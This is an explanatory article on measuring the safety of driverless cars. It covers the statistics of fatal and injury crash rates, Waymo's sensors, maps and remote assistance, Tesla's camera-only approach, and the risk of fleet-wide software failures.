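Deaths are much rarer than injuries. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, worked out how far a fleet must drive without a single death to show that its death rate is below a given level:

miles needed = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − death rate per mile)

Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is below the earlier US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10, which reduces the distance to 272 million miles.

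Waymo's cars have driven almost that distance, and they have been involved in a fatal crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind in September 2025 as it pulled into a car park. The impact sent the rider into another car's path, and the rider later died in hospital. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the crash still counts in a comparison with human drivers, because their figures also include crashes in which the driver was blameless.

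Each death raises the distance required. The national rate is also a poor match, because it covers rural roads and freeways and counts people killed, while a company's record counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) warns that the bell curve is inaccurate for such small counts, so this table uses the Poisson distribution, which suits rare events:

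| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, national rate | Miles needed, city-street rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

Based on the fatal crash rate on city streets, 271 million miles would be enough for a statistically significant result on deaths with one fatal crash, but not with two. Waymo says it has too few miles for such a result, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

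Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below some limit. To estimate it to within 20 per cent, a company would need to observe (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the old national rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 42 years at the four million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in early 2026.

### What stands in for inference

Part of the explanation is that people often don't use the world models they have. A driver looking at a phone does not anticipate the child behind the van. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol played a part in 41 per cent of US fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human benchmark measures how people drive on average, not how well they could drive.

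These lapses probably don't account for the whole difference. Even if the three never overlapped, they would cover 53.5 per cent of fatal crashes, well short of 82 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the figures are for deaths rather than injuries and leave out speeding. It still suggests that Waymo's cars avoid many crashes that sober, attentive people have, and several things other than human-like inference could help them do so.

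Better sensors let driverless cars measure some things that human drivers have to estimate. Lidar measures the distance and shape of objects, even at night, and radar measures their speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. A person turning across oncoming traffic has to judge how fast the nearest car is approaching, while a Waymo can measure it. Jang found that the share of crashes that happened during such turns was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. But a van blocks lidar just as it blocks a person's view, and no sensor can measure why a police car is driving slowly.

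The cars also watch in all directions at once and never look away. Teoh and colleagues counted two crashes in which a driverless Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead, where human drivers would have had about 22. Jang looked across companies and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Constant attention is nearly enough to deal with a car braking in plain view, but it helps less when the driverless car sees a row of cones and misinterprets it.

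A car that reacts faster has less need to predict hazards, because it can respond to them later and still stop in time. With the braking assumed in earlier examples, a car that responds in half a second can pass the van at 27 km/h and still stop for a child who appears 8 metres ahead. A driver who takes a full second has to slow to about 20 km/h to stop in the same distance. If the child appears 2 metres ahead, neither can stop in time at those speeds.

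Detailed maps help make up for what a car's sensors can't see, as long as the hidden thing doesn't move. If a lorry hides a stop sign or fog covers a bend, the map still shows it. Waymo says maps also free the onboard computer to process whatever is new. But a map can't show a hidden child, and it can mislead the car if a crew closed a lane an hour ago.

The restricted operational design domain keeps the cars away from some of the situations they handle worst. During the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, and the cities where Waymo operates get no appreciable snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds give the car more time to react to whatever its software failed to predict. This protection lasts only while the car stays inside its domain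 and the conditions there don't change.

When the software can't interpret a scene, it can request help from a person. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars drove more than four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles per agent per hour, so the agents could be steering them for at most a tiny part of that distance. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

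Remote agents' advice can still supply an inference that the software lacks, such as what an officer's gesture means. The number of questions cars ask per thousand miles would measure this dependence better than the number of staff. Agents also give wrong answers, as one did about a school bus in Austin, and they can't keep up when hundreds of cars ask at once. After a Senate inquiry into seven companies, Senator Markey's office (2026) described "a patchwork of safety practices" for remote staff.

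If all else fails, the car can stop. A stationary car on a slow street rarely hurts anybody, and there is no clear sign that Waymo's cars get hit more often because they are cautious. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of them 40 per cent less often than into human-driven cars, although that difference could be due to chance. But stopping is safe only in some places. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. Understanding AI reports that four vehicles drove round it. The fifth collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

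### Cameras alone

Tesla has chosen to do without some of these substitutes, including lidar, and relies on cameras. The company argues that people drive using their eyes, that road signs and signals suit a driver who can see, and that cheap cameras on millions of cars supply an enormous amount of training data. With enough data, a network could learn to judge distance and speed from images.

Software with a single camera image has to infer how far away things are, for example from apparent size:

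distance = real height × focal length ÷ height in the image

A 1.2-metre child 30 metres away looks as tall in a camera image as a 1.7-metre adult 42.5 metres away. Software that mistook the child for an adult and relied on height alone would overestimate the distance by 12.5 metres. Real networks also use other clues, such as where the feet meet the ground and how the image changes as the car moves, so the error should usually be much smaller. Lidar measures the distance directly instead of estimating it from such clues.

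Waymo's cars drove their 200 million miles with all three kinds of sensor, so their record shows that the combination works. It doesn't show how cameras alone would have done, although Waymo, a competitor of Tesla, cites it as proof that cameras are not enough. The four crashes in glare, fog and dust that prompted NHTSA's investigation of Tesla are more direct, though limited, evidence of a weakness in relying on cameras alone. The dispute matters less for hidden road users than for badly lit or distant ones, since neither design can see through a van.

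There is very little evidence about Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. Understanding AI found that the company reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none between August and mid-March 2026. Tesla redacts most of the important details in its reports, including the description of what happened. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash.

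A company wouldn't need many miles to test whether its cars have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers. Waymo puts the human rate in Austin at 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. A company with two injury crashes on record would need about 1.9 million miles to claim a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence. Tesla would have to count miles with and without a supervisor in the car separately, because a supervisor prevents some crashes that the software would have caused.

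### Rare situations and different mistakes

A low average crash rate partly answers the worry about rare situations. Waymo argues that at its scale, pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars are a regular event, so its crash rate could not be this low if the cars handled them badly. This argument is convincing for anything that happens once in a million miles, but much less so for rarer events. If the software had a fault that injured somebody once every 50 million miles, it would add about five crashes to the 180 in Waymo's record so far, and the reduction would still round to 82 per cent.

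The comparison leaves out some failures. The crash on Route 101 is not counted in the 82 per cent, because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. Leaving out such cases is consistent, since police data also omit human-driven cars that nobody hit. But human drivers seldom stop in a freeway lane because they have reached the edge of their permitted area, so the rule excludes more of the typical mistakes of driverless cars than of human drivers. The Verge Today (2026) makes a similar point about blocked junctions and delayed emergency vehicles. In March 2026, a Waymo held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

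The recorded crashes of driverless cars differ in kind from those of human drivers. Understanding AI reviewed seven months of Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one, the Santa Monica crash, involved a moving Waymo that ran into somebody and could plausibly share the blame. The other possible mistakes were mostly excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place or staying there too long. In Arizona, a car ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. In Jang's comparison, too, when vehicles travelling in the same direction sideswiped each other, the driverless car was stationary in 65 per cent of cases and the human-driven car in 6 per cent.

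Companies write these crash reports, and their wording could make their cars look more passive than they were. Jang used a language model to identify from the written descriptions which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model's result matched in only seven. Jang therefore calculated the rear-end ratio from the contact points rather than the descriptions.

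The most important difference from human drivers may be that a whole fleet can fail at once. At the beginning of April 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Human drivers make mistakes separately, so last year's crash rate is a fair guide to next year's. Cars in a fleet share software, so years of low crash rates are a much weaker guide to how much harm one fleet-wide failure could do.
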